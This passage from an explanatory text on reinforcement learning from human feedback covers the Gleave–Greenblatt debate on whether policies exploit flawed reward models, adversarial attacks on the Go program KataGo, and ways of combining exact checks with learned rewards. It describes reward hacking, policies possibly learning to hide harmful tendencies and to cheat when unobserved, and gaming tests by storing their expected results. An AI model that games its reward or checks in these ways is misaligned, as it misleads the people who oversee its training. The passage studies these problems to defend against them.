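The logarithmic limit on what can be learned from comparisons may be less restrictive when labels are collected during training. Aouad and colleagues assume that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of which answers are good, and they leave adaptive collection to future work. Someone who labels only the starting policy's answers needs about a million of them to find a one-in-a-million answer. If each round of training could make the policy produce only answers from the top 1% of its previous range, three rounds with a few hundred labels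 each would reach the same level. Real training is far less efficient, but the example shows why the timing of labels can matter as much as their number.

Fresh labels don't correct the labellers' mistakes, and they may arrive too slowly. Even checking whether a round has raised the preference rate by 5 percentage points takes nearly 800 judgements, and a policy may be exploiting a new error before people have finished labelling examples of the last one.

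### Do weak reward models only cost more labels?

Researchers disagree about how far fresh labels can solve the problem. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Adam Gleave (2023) argued that many AI safety plans depend on "helper" systems, such as reward models, to guide or check a main system. Those plans may fail if the main system can exploit errors in the helpers. RLHF rewards the policy for exploiting such errors in the reward model, and Gleave saw a significant risk that the policy would find them faster than people could correct them.

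Gleave, of FAR.AI, did not expect better AI systems to remove these weaknesses automatically. He gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe.

Gleave's main evidence came from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs trained to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human player. They did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of games by tricking KataGo into serious blunders. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. According to Gleave, an attacker trained from scratch could win decisively against the original KataGo after 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received, and against the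 version trained to resist after 6% as much as that version had received.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed in the comments on Gleave's essay. He argued that when a policy exploits a reward model in ordinary RLHF, the bad answers appear among those that people label, so the next reward model learns to score them lower. This process then repeats. Each reward model therefore only needs to be right about what the current policy writes, for long enough to improve the policy a little.

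On this view, a weak reward model means engineers need more labels for the same improvement. Greenblatt thought the number of extra labels was already acceptable and was falling as models grew, and that companies had strong commercial reasons to reduce it further. If they failed, he expected the product to be less useful rather than dangerous. He accepted that the people giving feedback must not be fooled themselves, but considered that a different problem.

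Gleave largely agreed about ordinary RLHF. At worst, he wrote, the policy would jump from one error to another and be useless but probably not very dangerous. But he thought people might need to provide far more labels than Greenblatt expected. Suppose an answer can contain any combination of 20 misleading features. Twenty kinds of correction are enough if the reward model learns about each feature separately, but more than a million are needed if people have to correct each combination separately.

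They also disagreed about tasks too complex for people to judge without help from other AI systems. Greenblatt thought much the same argument would apply. Gleave did not, because a person who can't recognise a bad answer can't correct it, and the AI systems helping them judge may have exploitable errors too.

Gleave worried most about what the policy learns while its reward is wrong. While exploiting the reward model, the policy might develop a tendency to work against people's interests, and later corrections might teach it to hide that tendency instead of removing it. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect this.

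Later evidence supports parts of both arguments. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of defending Go programs. Each protected against known attacks but failed against new kinds. This suggests that repeated correction can go on for a long time without producing a robust system. However, the attackers could keep training against a fixed opponent, whereas in RLHF engineers can replace the reward model that the policy is trained against. A reward model can also be useful without withstanding every attack.

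Greenblatt also suggested that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, should avoid the problem altogether. Gleave suspected that DPO would only hide it. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues that found the same rise and fall in quality with methods of this kind, so Gleave was probably right.

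Greenblatt's position seems stronger for ordinary chatbots. Companies have trained useful assistants with imperfect reward models, and GPT-4o's flattery came at least partly from users rewarding it, a preference that a more robust reward model would have learned just as well. Gleave's position is stronger where people cannot judge the work.

Researchers could settle more of the dispute by running many rounds of RLHF and counting the new labels needed in each round to stop the policy exploiting the reward model. It would support Greenblatt's view if that number fell over time, and fell further with larger models, and Gleave's if new errors appeared as quickly as people corrected the old ones. Researchers could then repeat the experiment on problems with known answers that the labellers could not work out themselves, to test whether new labels still help when labellers need assistance to judge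 the policy's answers.

Gleave proposed returning the policy to an earlier saved copy whenever people correct the reward model, so that it loses whatever it learned from the faulty scores. Researchers could also test the claim about hidden tendencies by comparing a policy reset this way with one that exploited the reward model and then received corrections. If the corrected policy cheated more often than the reset one when its inputs suggested that nobody was checking, exploiting the reward model would have done damage beyond the cost of labels.

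### Combining learned scores with exact checks

Exact checks reduce the number of errors the learned metric can introduce, because a rule decides part of the result. A program can check whether code passes its tests, and a reward model can then judge whether it is easy to read. DeepSeek used rules for mathematics and programming, and reward models for general requests. The hybrid answer checkers used a language model only for answers that the rules had rejected.

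The simplest way to combine an answer's score from a check with its score from a reward model is to add them, but a high reward-model score can then outweigh a failed check. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point from the check and 1.0 from the reward model, for a total of 2.0. A wrong answer that flatters the user earns nothing from the check but 2.5 from the reward model, so its total is higher. Giving the check more weight helps only until the policy finds an answer with an even higher reward-model score. Such scores can be large, as with the optimised nonsense that scored more than twice as high as GPT-5's answers.

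A gate prevents the policy from making up for a wrong answer with a pleasant style. If the answer passes a correctness check, the reward is the learned score. Otherwise, the reward is a fixed value lower than any learned score. Engineers usually have to set a minimum for the learned score to guarantee that the fixed value is lower, because a reward model has no natural minimum. The policy can still exploit the reward model among answers that pass.

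The gate also makes the check's errors more harmful. If the rule fails to recognise a correct answer, a high learned score can't make up for it. On a hard problem, all eight answers in a group may fail and receive the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. Adding the scores instead would still give different rewards to answers that the reward model scored differently, but on a problem the policy can't solve, those differences may have little to do with correctness.

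A written rule can also correct a known bias in the learned score. In other experiments with the same kind of instructions, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. Engineers can subtract a small amount from the score for each extra word, which reduces the reward for padding. But the right amount differs between requests for a definition and requests for a detailed plan, so a fixed deduction will penalise some answers that need to be long.

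An exact check gives less protection when its mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets a very high learned score, and the check rejects 95% of these answers. Only one answer in 20,000 is then bad and still passes, so best-of-n can draw 20 times as many answers with the same chance of including one. If the remaining 5% pass for unrelated reasons, they will also be hard to exploit through reinforcement learning. But if they all use the same trick, such as storing the expected results of a test, the policy can learn to use it every time. Engineers can look for such a pattern by reading the highest-scoring answers that pass, and then change the check before they continue training.
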